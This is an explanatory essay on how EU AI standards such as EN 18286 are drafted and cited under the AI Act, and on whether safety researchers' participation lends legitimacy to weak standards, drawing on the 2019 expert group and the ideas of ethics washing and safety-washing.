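# Does safety researchers' participation legitimize weak AI standards?

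## How are AI standards written, and who takes part?

A technical standard is a published set of requirements or guidance agreed by a recognised body. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Electrical engineering and food safety have had standards for generations. Committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence since about 2018, and the European Union has now tied some of them to a law.

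Companies that build AI send staff to the committees that write AI standards. Academics, consumer groups, trade unions and public authorities also take part, and safety researchers can too. Safety researchers here means people who work on preventing serious harm from AI and do not represent a company that must comply. People disagree about whether they should take part. A safety researcher may improve a standard, but she may also lend her reputation to a weak one, which a company can meet without reducing risk to the level the law requires or the evidence warrants. Much of the dispute is about who drafts the text, who can delay it, and who decides it is good enough.

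### Laws, guidance, codes and standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Like much EU product law since 1985, it specifies the results required and leaves the methods to others. Article 9 obliges a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) to reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, or by what measure. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in an overview of the European process, list these among the gaps that a standard could fill. They also warn against expecting numerical limits. A food standard can cap lead content because laboratories have long experience of testing food. AI is too varied and too new for that, so they expect its standards to describe procedures that only work when applied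 with expert judgement.

The European Parliament and the Council passed the Act, which binds every company in its scope. Other documents besides standards help explain it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes guidelines on how it interprets particular articles. For general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, the Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a voluntary code of practice. In *Generative AI and international standardization*, Hallensleben (2025), who chairs the European AI standards committee, compared drafting the code with standards work. He wrote that many parties take part in both, but officials lead the code from the top down and to a much shorter deadline.

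A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. It is also voluntary, so a company may ignore it and rely on its own reading of the law. But once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities have to disprove compliance. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, no code of practice confers this advantage.

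### One standard from request to citation

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete the whole process. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" has an unusual meaning here, compliance with the Act, and that the standard covers the internal procedures by which a provider ensures compliance, from design control and testing to the reporting of serious incidents. Article 17 of the Act covers these same procedures.

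In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart), to write standards on high-risk AI. It replaced the request in 2025 to fit the final AI Act. The two bodies had already set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

CEN-CENELEC describe part of JTC 21's job as adopting the output of its international counterpart, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of the world standards bodies ISO and IEC, and the United States and China also take part in it. Its standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. JTC 21 could have used this text for Article 17 of the Act, but the European Commission examined it and rejected it for that purpose. In a reply to the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained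 that the standard's concept of "risk" and its aims differed from the Act's. A new European work item was therefore approved in October 2024.

A working group of experts then wrote the draft. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the members, though an employer may. A code of conduct commits them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even if whoever pays their salary and travel would prefer otherwise, and confidentiality rules forbid them from revealing working drafts or discussions. Commission officials attend as observers and do not vote or draft, but they can still have influence. In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and objected, among other things, to the level of detail in the technical requirements.

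When the experts agree on a draft, it goes out to public enquiry. For EN 18286, this ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, had those twelve weeks to gather comments at home, send them in and vote. The comments then go back to the working group. Pouget and colleagues write that two countries often want opposite changes, and that the experts can look for a compromise or reject a comment and risk that the country behind it later votes against the standard. The experts can also drop the disputed material, but the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission requested.

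National bodies then vote a second time, in the formal vote. If they approve the text, only minor edits are allowed, and if they reject it, it can go back for another round. Under a 2025 fast-track procedure, CEN and CENELEC can skip this second vote for delayed AI standards that pass the enquiry. According to Digital Policy Alert, they adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and published it the same month.

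Publication by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect by itself. The Commission first checks the text against the Act and its own request, using a checklist that requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. It cites the standard in the Official Journal only after this check, as it did for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, almost three years and five months after the original request. A member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection after citation. By the time EN 18286 was cited, the EU had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that it did so partly so that the standards could be ready.

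### Experts draft, countries vote

Experts in the working group draft the European standard, but national standards bodies vote on it. A safety researcher who joins the relevant committee at DIN, the German body, can help settle Germany's comments and its vote. DIN may also appoint her to the European working group, where she argues over the wording. But at the enquiry and the formal vote, DIN casts one vote for Germany, and if the rest of the German committee supports a clause she thinks is dangerous, Germany votes for it.

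The working group decides by consensus. ISO/IEC Guide 2 defines this as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, following a process that tries to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not be unanimous. The European bodies use the same definition.

"Sustained opposition" requires more than disagreement. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two bodies' rules of procedure, an objector must voice her objection in a minuted meeting and maintain it. The objection must also be incompatible with the emerging agreement and have the support of an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders judge case by case whether it has that support. If they decide it does, they must try in good faith to resolve the matter, but they need not succeed, and the objection is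 not a veto. If they decide it doesn't, they note the objection and carry on. A lone researcher is therefore in a weak position under these rules, and much depends on whether the chair sees her as an individual or as the representative of an interest.

A safety researcher may have more influence in practice than the formal rules suggest. Hallensleben writes that work on a draft continues until "most stakeholders" can agree, and that although no threshold is fixed, people in the field generally take this to mean close to unanimity. Since delay hurts everyone, this gives some bargaining power to a stubborn minority, including a company that wants a requirement removed.

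Much of the bargaining over a standard is about whether a clause says "shall" or "should". "Shall" marks a requirement that anyone claiming to follow the standard must meet, while a company can skip a "should", which is only a recommendation, and still claim conformity. Suppose a researcher contributes the clause "the provider shall have an independent team test the system before release". If "shall" is changed to "should", the rest of the clause stays the same, but no company has to hire the team. A "shall" clause can also require little if it only obliges the provider to consider something or choose from a menu. Smith notes that a European standard for the Act may not let providers pick from a list of controls the way ISO/IEC 42001 does.

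### Ways in, and what they cost

Most people who take part in writing AI standards do so through a committee of their national standards body. In late 2024 Hallensleben counted more than 140 experts in JTC 21 and estimated that another 1,000 to 2,000 sat on some 24 national "mirror" committees, which follow the European work and prepare their country's comments and votes. SC 42 also works through mirror committees, and more than 50 countries have committees that follow international or European standards work.

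Researchers can also take part by serving as experts for one of four stakeholder organisations that EU law recognises and the EU helps to fund: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small firms. This lets them comment and attend meetings without joining a national committee. SBS supplies the convenor of the working group behind EN 18286, and ANEC reports in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to that standard from the beginning. None of the four has AI safety as its mandate, so a researcher who takes this route argues for consumers or workers, whose interests often but not always align with AI safety.

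An organisation can also obtain partner or liaison status. Smith counts seventeen organisations that had it in JTC 21 at the time of the EN 18286 enquiry, including ANEC, ETUC and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. They can send comments, but only countries can vote. The status is attractive to a safety institute because it lets the institute speak under its own name. Anyone else can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have settled most of the text.

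National committees typically charge a participation fee, which varies by country. Reading a draft can also cost money. DIN (2026) sells its edition of the EN 18286 draft from 149.80 euros. StandICT, an EU-funded grant programme, has paid more than 7 million euros to over 900 European experts, an average of somewhat under 8,000 euros each, mostly for work in international bodies. The recognised organisations receive more, but their funding has to cover every field from toys to batteries. The European Commission reports yearly averages of 1.37 million euros for ANEC and 366,000 euros for ETUC.

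Time is probably the bigger obstacle. EN 18286 took 21 months from approval of the work item to adoption, and a researcher who wanted to defend a clause would have had to take part for most of that period. According to Hallensleben, some large companies employ people to work on standards full time, while experts from universities and civil society fit the meetings around other work and struggle to find travel money. The full-time staff also know the procedures better, which makes it easier for them to advance their employers' agendas.

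In October 2026, the Commission proposed stronger obligations on standards bodies to ensure that civil society and academics can take part, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The proposal also includes a duty to cut the cost of participation for small and medium-sized firms, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to any of it.

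Outsiders cannot tell how many safety researchers have joined by any of these routes. The only affiliation the committee's online platform shows for an expert is the national body that appointed them, and a 2025 JTC 21 survey sorted members into broad groups such as civil society and academia. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

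### A good text and an accepted one

The quality of a standard is different from how widely regulators, courts, customers and the public accept it. Quality depends on whether a company that meets all the requirements will have reduced the risk enough. ISO/IEC 42001 already had the backing of an international process when the Commission found it inadequate for Article 17. It may still be a good standard for its own purposes, but the finding shows that acceptance in one setting doesn't establish that a standard is suitable for another. Efforts to gain acceptance can also weaken a standard, as when a working group drops a contested requirement to win over the last few countries.

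Standards bodies are not elected. Hallensleben attributes their legitimacy to consensus and to including everyone the standard affects, but adds that unequal resources weaken that legitimacy in practice. Consensus and inclusion are features of the process, so a reader could check them without reading the standard. Legitimation here means the extra acceptance a standard gains from who took part in writing it, rather than from what it requires. Every six months, CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission on how they have secured the "effective participation" of societal groups, among others. A researcher who attends the meetings can count towards that report even if none of their arguments succeed.

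## What is the case for and against taking part?

The case against taking part applies even to researchers who win some of their points in committee. It has four steps:

1. The standard is weak, and it is still weak after the researchers have improved it.
2. Because independent experts helped to write it, regulators, courts and customers accept it more readily.
3. More companies therefore rely on it, when otherwise they would have had to satisfy something else.
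4. This extra reliance does more harm than the researchers' edits prevent.

The argument against taking part applies even to competent researchers acting in good faith. Suppose a draft doesn't require companies to test a system before release. A researcher persuades the working group to add this requirement, but can't persuade it to require testers who are independent of the provider. The text is now better. But if a regulator who would have sent the old draft back accepts the new one, companies will test their own systems, claim conformity and avoid closer scrutiny. The argument fails if any of its steps is false. The improved text might be good enough to deserve wide acceptance. Or people outside the committee might not care who wrote it, in which case the researchers have improved the text without making it more widely accepted by lending their names.

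People who favour joining have a reply, which also goes in steps:

1. Companies will write the standard whether or not safety researchers come.
2. The text will be worse without them.
3. Companies will rely on the worse text anyway, because the law or their customers reward them for it.
4. Staying away therefore leads to more harm than joining.

One more safety researcher in JTC 21 may change little, since ANEC and ETUC also send experts who argue for stricter requirements. Companies also cannot be sure of relying on whatever they write, because the Commission might refuse to cite a text that industry had drafted alone, just as it turned down ISO/IEC 42001. But once the Commission has cited a standard, the presumption of conformity applies no matter who helped draft it.

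Both sides can agree that a draft standard is weak and that researchers would improve it. They disagree about how much researchers would change the draft and how much their participation would help it gain acceptance. Experiments can test the effect on acceptance, while the evidence on how much researchers change drafts comes mostly from case studies. Besides simply joining or staying out, researchers can join and then criticise the result in public or resign, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit.

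### The European expert group of 2018–2019

Members of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI publicly argued over a version of this question in April 2019, when the Commission presented the ethics guidelines they had spent nine months writing. The guidelines were voluntary and were not a technical standard, so following them gave a company no presumption of conformity. Most of the evidence about the group comes from academic ethicists and consumer and digital-rights organisations, and very little of it concerns safety researchers.

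The group had 52 members. One of them, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, listed their backgrounds in his slides for a talk at the European Parliament in March 2019: 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count the industry's lobbying associations with the companies, which brings the total to 26, half the group. They interviewed Metzinger and other members about how the text came about. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told them that industry dominated the group. She pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by its own AI expert, by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and by the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

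Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the document. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. The draft had ruled things out, but the published text mentions tensions between principles and asks developers to weigh them and document their choices. Like changing "shall" to "should" in a standard, this replaces a prohibition with a request that lets a company make almost any trade-off as long as it writes down its reasons.

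Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. The account of how the term was deleted therefore comes from people who lost the argument, although anyone can check that the term is gone.

The group also dropped a section on long-term risks, this time under pressure from academics. Metzinger and others had written about systems that might one day become intelligent enough to act independently of people, or develop consciousness or their own morality. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but did not want the guidelines to ignore it. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw from the group if the passage stayed. Only a footnote remained, saying that some members saw such risks while "many others consider this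 unrealistic". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about the risks of advanced AI, is probably the closest to a safety researcher of anyone involved. He was not a member, but he helped Metzinger with some text towards the end of the group's work and later wrote that their efforts had not made it into the final version.

The episode suggests that independent experts don't always push for the same things. Industry members seem to be the reason the guidelines lost their red lines, but two academics threatened to leave and so got rid of the passage that a safety researcher would have cared about most. The threat presumably worked because the group wanted their names on the result, which suggests that its other members thought a respected name was valuable. It also shows that people with respected names can use them to bargain, as those who favour joining would hope.

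### "The best in the world"

Metzinger immediately criticized the guidelines in an article about European "ethics washing" for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. In excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and thought the talk of "trustworthy AI" served to make a large investment strategy look good. But he also wrote that this compromise, of which he was "not proud", was "the best in the world on the subject", and that the United States and China had nothing comparable. In passages quoted by Häggström, Metzinger praised the text's grounding in European fundamental rights and found its abstract principles at least acceptable. He thought the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

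These judgements are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Metzinger ranked the guidelines first in the world by comparing them with what other governments had published. Whether the ethicists did harm by taking part depends on what Europe would have had otherwise. The guidelines could be better than anything from the US or Chinese government and still do damage if they delayed a European law.

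Metzinger thought they might. On his slides he defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Klöver and Fanta report one delay inside the group, which was also supposed to advise the Commission on how to regulate AI. Its members stopped discussing laws in November 2018 for fear that the ethics guidelines would be late. This helped DIGITALEUROPE and its member companies, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the delay was not long, as the group published its policy recommendations in June 2019.

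Bonefeld-Dahl defended the guidelines on the day the Commission presented them. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she argued that companies and governments using AI needed concrete, pragmatic guidance. She also argued that public bodies, firms and citizens should try out the group's assessment list before the group finalised the document, since only practical trials would reveal unforeseen consequences. That was a reasonable argument when few people had experience of applying such rules. But she also called the result a "breakthrough" because it came from a very diverse group, using the group's membership to legitimize the text. Her statement is good evidence that an industry association will use participation in this way, but it doesn't show whether she convinced anyone.

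Other members criticised the text but partly supported it. Fanny Hidvegi represented the digital-rights organisation Access Now in the group and co-wrote its paper *Laying down the law on AI*, which criticised the Commission for appointing mostly business representatives and only a handful from civil society. She and her co-author wanted the Commission to set red lines after all. They also thought lawmakers would find it easier to turn the guidelines' principles into binding rules later because they rested on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, an advantage that Metzinger's critics and supporters could both accept.

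By early 2020, Metzinger was more bitter. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, another member, complained that the Commission had released its White Paper on AI that February without waiting for the group's final results or sending its members a copy. They concluded that the few ethicists among the group's 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They still praised parts of the White Paper, above all a proposal to assess high-risk AI systems before companies could sell them in Europe.

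That proposal foreshadowed the AI Act, which also bans some uses outright. Article 5 prohibits practices including social scoring and certain types of biometric surveillance (Verfassungsblog, 2024), which resemble two of the red lines that the expert group dropped. The group's June 2019 recommendations also helped prepare for legislation. They called for risk-based AI governance and a survey of existing EU law, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. It is hard to say how much credit the ethicists deserve, as lawmakers had other sources of advice. But the guidelines did not prevent binding rules. Any harm they did must have come from making the law later or weaker than it would otherwise have been, which nobody can observe directly.

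### Ethics washing, safety-washing and co-optation

The term "ethics washing" predates Metzinger's use of it. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits it to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner thought ethics was becoming the new form of industry self-regulation, and he cited the Commission's plan for the guidelines as one example. He asked why the Commission, if it wanted to base the guidelines on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, did not simply call for people to implement those rights.

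Wagner did not reject all ethics work. He proposed six minimum conditions for taking it seriously:

- early and regular participation by everyone with a stake in the outcome
- external, independent oversight
- transparency about why decisions were taken
- a stable list of values, with a justification for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights
- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law, especially where they conflict

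Participation is only one of the six. The expert group had a varied membership, but the public had to learn from members' conversations with journalists how the red lines had disappeared. A standards committee with an excellent mix of experts could fail on transparency in the same way.

Ethics washing, as Metzinger defines it, involves organising a debate in order to delay regulation. Outsiders can seldom prove that purpose. The objection to joining a standards committee is easier to defend in this respect, because it depends only on effects. Even if every member of a committee sincerely wanted a good standard, researchers could still do harm by making a bad one more acceptable.

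Scholl (2022) later proposed the word "safety-washing" in *Safetywashing*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. He modelled it on "greenwashing", where a company presents itself as kinder to the environment than it is. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was attracting more money and attention, and Scholl expected this to lead more people to exaggerate how much their projects helped. His example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every kind of software and described this as the safest path to general intelligence.

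Scholl also observed that greenwashing often does some good. A hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels may mainly want to save on laundry, but it probably saves some water too. Likewise, a weak standard may prevent some accidents and still mislead buyers about how safe a product is, so evidence of some benefit doesn't rule out safety-washing.

But a charge of safety-washing is harder to settle than a similar charge about the environment, because researchers still disagree about what makes an AI system safe, whereas an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions. People can easily use the term for any approach they dislike. Critics who apply it to a standard should say which risk a company could leave in place while meeting every requirement.

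Scholl's use of the word was followed two years later by *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to a problem of measurement. AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and advertise some of these as tests of safety. Ren and colleagues tested whether such benchmarks measure anything other than a model's general capability. They used the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning, to calculate a single capabilities score for each model. Their statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the one dimension along which the models differ most, and this dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

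Some benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that researchers had used to measure alignment with human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. By comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore raise its score on such a "safety" test just by training a larger model, and present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues add that a benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good, because it may measure something unimportant.

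A developer can do this kind of safety-washing with a graph and no help from a respected outsider. In disputes about standards, people usually use the term more broadly, to mean presenting an activity as making AI safer when it does little to do so. A single standard could involve both kinds. If it accepted a high score on MT-Bench as evidence of safety, a company could comply by making its model more capable, and a safety researcher on the committee would be lending her reputation to that test. She would also be well placed to spot the problem before the standard was published.

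The sociologist Philip Selznick described why an organisation might bring in its critics. His book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that built dams and supplied electricity in the American South. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes Selznick's definition of "cooptation" as an organisation absorbing new people into its leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. On this account, an organisation has most reason to admit people who could damage it from outside.

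If a well-known safety researcher who publishes criticism of draft standards joins JTC 21, its confidentiality rules may make her public criticism of the draft vaguer or stop it altogether, even if the committee adopts none of her changes. The usual objection to taking part is that her presence adds to the standard's reputation, but the standard may also benefit because she can no longer criticize it as freely in public.

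Selznick's case also offers some support for joining. The TVA won over farming institutions in the region by giving them a part in its agricultural programme, and they used this role to bend the agency's policies towards their own interests. But these institutions were already powerful, and Selznick distinguished their arrangement from one in which outsiders share public responsibility for decisions without gaining real control over them. An individual researcher on a standards committee has no vote at European level and no veto, so her position looks closer to the second arrangement unless the committee badly needs her agreement.

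### A simple model

The two arguments can be put into one small model. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented.

Let *a* be the harm where companies do not rely on the standard and something else applies, such as a regulator's own reading of the law. Let *w* be the harm where companies rely on a text written without the researchers, and *v* the harm where they rely on a text written with them. Let *s* be the share of cases in which companies rely on the standard if the researchers stay out, and *t* the share if they join. Average harm is then:

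- if the researchers stay out: *s* × *w* + (1 − *s*) × *a*
- if the researchers join: *t* × *v* + (1 − *t*) × *a*

Joining does less harm when *t*(*a* − *v*) is greater than *s*(*a* − *w*). Three examples give different results:

| Example | *a* | *w* | *v* | *s* | *t* | Harm if they join | Harm if they stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful edits, slightly more reliance | 10 | 14 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
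| Minor edits, much more reliance | 10 | 14 | 13 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Useful edits, poor alternative | 20 | 14 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 14.4 | 16.4 |

In the example with useful edits and slightly more reliance, the standard causes more harm than the alternative even after the researchers have worked on it (12 against 10), but joining is still the better choice. In 60% of cases, companies would have relied on the standard anyway, and the edits reduce harm by 2, which lowers the average by 1.2. In another 10%, companies switch to the standard because the researchers took part, and harm rises by 2, which adds only 0.2 to the average.

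Taking part does more harm than good when the edits are minor and reliance on the standard grows a lot. The edits reduce harm by 1 in the 30% of cases where companies would have relied on the standard anyway, which lowers average harm by 0.3. But in another 60% of cases, participation leads companies to switch to a standard that is worse by 3 than what would otherwise have applied, which raises average harm by 1.8. Opponents of joining have this situation in mind.

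With a poor alternative, only *a* differs from the first row of the table. The standard is just as weak, but each company that switches to it now reduces harm from 20 to 12. Extra reliance does harm only if the text is worse than what would apply in its place. Someone who objects to taking part therefore has to show that a standard is weak, and also say what companies would face without it and why that would be better. For high-risk AI in Europe, the alternative is the AI Act without a standard. How well that would work depends on how firmly the authorities would enforce wording such as "judged to be acceptable".

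The result also depends on how many companies would rely on the standard without the researchers. In the first row, joining would be better even if it led every company to rely on the text, because harm would be 12, still below 12.4. In the second row, joining is worse if it raises reliance from 30% to more than 40%. The objection is therefore most convincing when few people would trust the standard without the researchers and the researchers can make only small changes to it. It is weaker where the law already leads most companies to use the standard, because the researchers' joining can then increase reliance only a little.

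The model leaves out what else the researchers could have done with their time and what they can no longer say publicly after joining. It also holds *a* fixed, although joining may change it. Lawmakers who see respected researchers working on a standard may decide that stricter rules can wait. Suppose that in the first example the researchers' joining raises *a* from 10 to 14. The harm is then 12.6 if they join, slightly more than the 12.4 if they stay out, even though their edits are as good as before. Metzinger feared something similar from the ethics guidelines.

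Refusing to take part can also raise *a*. If it slowed the drafting, it might give lawmakers a reason to postpone the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems again.

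## How does following a standard protect a company?

In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard gains a legal advantage that does not depend on who wrote the standard. In an American negligence case, a standard is usually one piece of evidence among others, and the other side can call a witness to attack it. Whether safety researchers' participation makes a weak standard more useful to a company therefore depends on which kind of legal protection the company is seeking.

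### A company that sells hiring software

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, following a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the requirements that the standard covers. For EN 18286, these are Article 17's requirements on quality management, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox on the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission announced the decision on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

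Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, which the Act treats as high-risk. Article 17 requires the company to have written procedures for this software, including how it manages data and which staff are accountable. If the company follows EN 18286 and an authority still thinks its procedures are inadequate, the authority has to show why. Without the standard, the company would have to defend procedures of its own design, and the authority might read Article 17 more strictly than the company did.

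The presumption doesn't extend to the software itself. The company must show separately that it has reduced the risks, that its training data are suitable, that a person can oversee the system, and that the rankings are accurate enough. If the software learned from past hiring decisions and ranks women below equally qualified men, the company could follow every procedure in EN 18286 and still breach Article 10, which requires it to examine its data for bias.

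For most hiring software, the Act lets the provider carry out its own conformity assessment before the product goes on sale, without a check by an outside body. The provider compares its quality system with Article 17 and its technical documentation with the other requirements, then signs a declaration that the product complies. Following a standard helps the provider make this assessment and defend it if an authority later questions the result.

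EN 18286 gives a company fairly narrow protection, but the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC also covers Articles 10 to 15, which deal with data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. If the Commission cites standards on these subjects, the presumption will apply to the product as well as the company's procedures. A weak standard on accuracy would probably do more harm than a weak one on quality management, because an authority would have to start by assuming that a poorly tested system was accurate enough.

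The hiring company has no high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, because the amended Act postponed them for employment systems from 2 August 2026. After that, a breach could cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). A small company may not need to follow the full standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, lets small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts.

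### What an authority can still do

Authorities can begin by checking whether the company follows the standard in practice, since it might have an excellent testing procedure on file but skip it whenever a release is late. The Act lets them demand the documentation and the data sets used in development and, under stricter conditions, the source code. If they find a breach, they can order the company to correct the system or take it off the market.

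The Act also covers cases where the standard is at fault. When a national authority restricts a system, Article 79 requires it to report whether the problem comes from shortcomings in a harmonised standard. A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object to the standard. Under Article 82, if a system meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to deal with the danger, so even full compliance doesn't guarantee that the company can keep selling its product.

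A manufacturer also cannot use standards to avoid the high-risk rules altogether. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), AI in machinery, toys and other regulated products can still count as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines even if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards and checks the product itself. Some companies had hoped that doing so would take their products out of the high-risk category.

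These powers matter only if authorities use them. The recitals of the amending regulation list delays in setting up national supervision among the reasons for changing the Act. The presumption leaves it to the authority to show that a company's procedures fall short, and an authority with few AI specialists will struggle to do that. The same standard could therefore protect a company much better in a country with a weak regulator than in one with a strong regulator.

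The European Union gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Our hiring company would answer to the AI Office if it built its software on its own general-purpose model, but normally to a national authority if it bought the model from someone else. The AI Office may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, order access to a system and recover the cost of enforcement from a company that has broken the rules. It may also appoint independent external experts to help it monitor compliance, and safety researchers could do that work without putting their names to a standard.

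### Does the Commission's check stop weak standards?

A weak standard gives companies no presumption of conformity unless the European Commission publishes a reference to it. Article 10(6) of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, allows the Commission to do so only if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If this check worked perfectly, a weak standard would remain a private document with no legal effect, and the objection to safety researchers taking part would have little force in Europe.

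The check has stopped at least one text, ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it refused to accept the standard for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" between the standard's concept of risk and the Act's. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, normally on an organisation's objectives. Under ISO's definition, a company that sells biased hiring software might see a serious risk if it expected a lawsuit and a small one if it thought nobody would notice, although the rejected applicants suffer the same harm either way. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for companies to assess how their systems affect people and society, but the Commission concluded that the standard's management system had a different overall objective from the one in the Act.

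In its February 2025 review, the Commission assessed the draft AI standards against the checklist it planned to use for its final decision. The main problems it found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. Gaps between standards matter because a company could follow two of them without anyone having set a demanding test. This could happen if the risk management standard left testing to the accuracy standard, and the accuracy standard assumed that the company had already chosen its tests.

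Figures from other industries suggest that such checks regularly find faults. The Commission often hires consultants to assess draft standards, in a programme run by the accounting and consulting firm EY. In slides for a webinar, EY's *The Annex Z* (2024) summarised 636 of their reports from October 2023 to June 2024, on products such as machinery, medical devices and toys. The most common serious faults were these:

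| Fault | Reports that found it |
|---|---|
| The annex did not properly link clauses of the standard to legal requirements | 268 (42%) |
| Tests were not reproducible, or did not suit the legal requirement | 179 (28%) |
| The annex was not detailed enough | 156 (25%) |
| The draft did not identify or consider all the relevant risks | 104 (16%) |

The annex is a table at the back of a harmonised standard that lists which clauses give a presumption for which part of the law. Errors in it can be serious because they may extend legal protection to a requirement that the standard barely addresses. But the consultants could object to a bad table in a strict standard as easily as in a lax one, so the findings on tests and missing risks are better evidence that the check catches weakness. The percentages also count reports, not standards, and the consultants may assess one standard up to four times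 as it develops. These figures don't show how many weak standards the Commission eventually cited.

For AI, the Commission is having its own officials review standards instead of consultants, but with the same checklist. The checklist suits physical products better than quality management. Under one of its criteria, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. Article 17 is about the company, so the reviewers cannot apply this criterion literally to EN 18286.

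A bigger problem is that the Commission compares the standard with the Act, and the Act is vague. A clause that limits a hiring system to a certain error rate might allow far too many errors, but the Act gives no figure for the reviewer to compare it with. The Commission says it will assess whether standards offer a "guaranteed level of protection", but also that it has no power to interfere with their technical content as long as the standards follow EU procedure and match the law's requirements. The check is therefore good at finding missing subjects and untestable wording, but seems less reliable when a standard covers the right subject and sets too weak a requirement.

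The reviewers are also close to the drafting. Five of the seven Commission officials registered as observers in JTC 21 work in an AI Office unit whose staff also provide expertise for the final review. They can raise problems while the experts can still fix them, but some officials may later judge wording they advised on. The reviewers are also under time pressure, since the Commission has urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with delays. If the Commission rejects a late standard, companies have to wait longer for help complying with the law, unless it writes its own "common specifications" instead.

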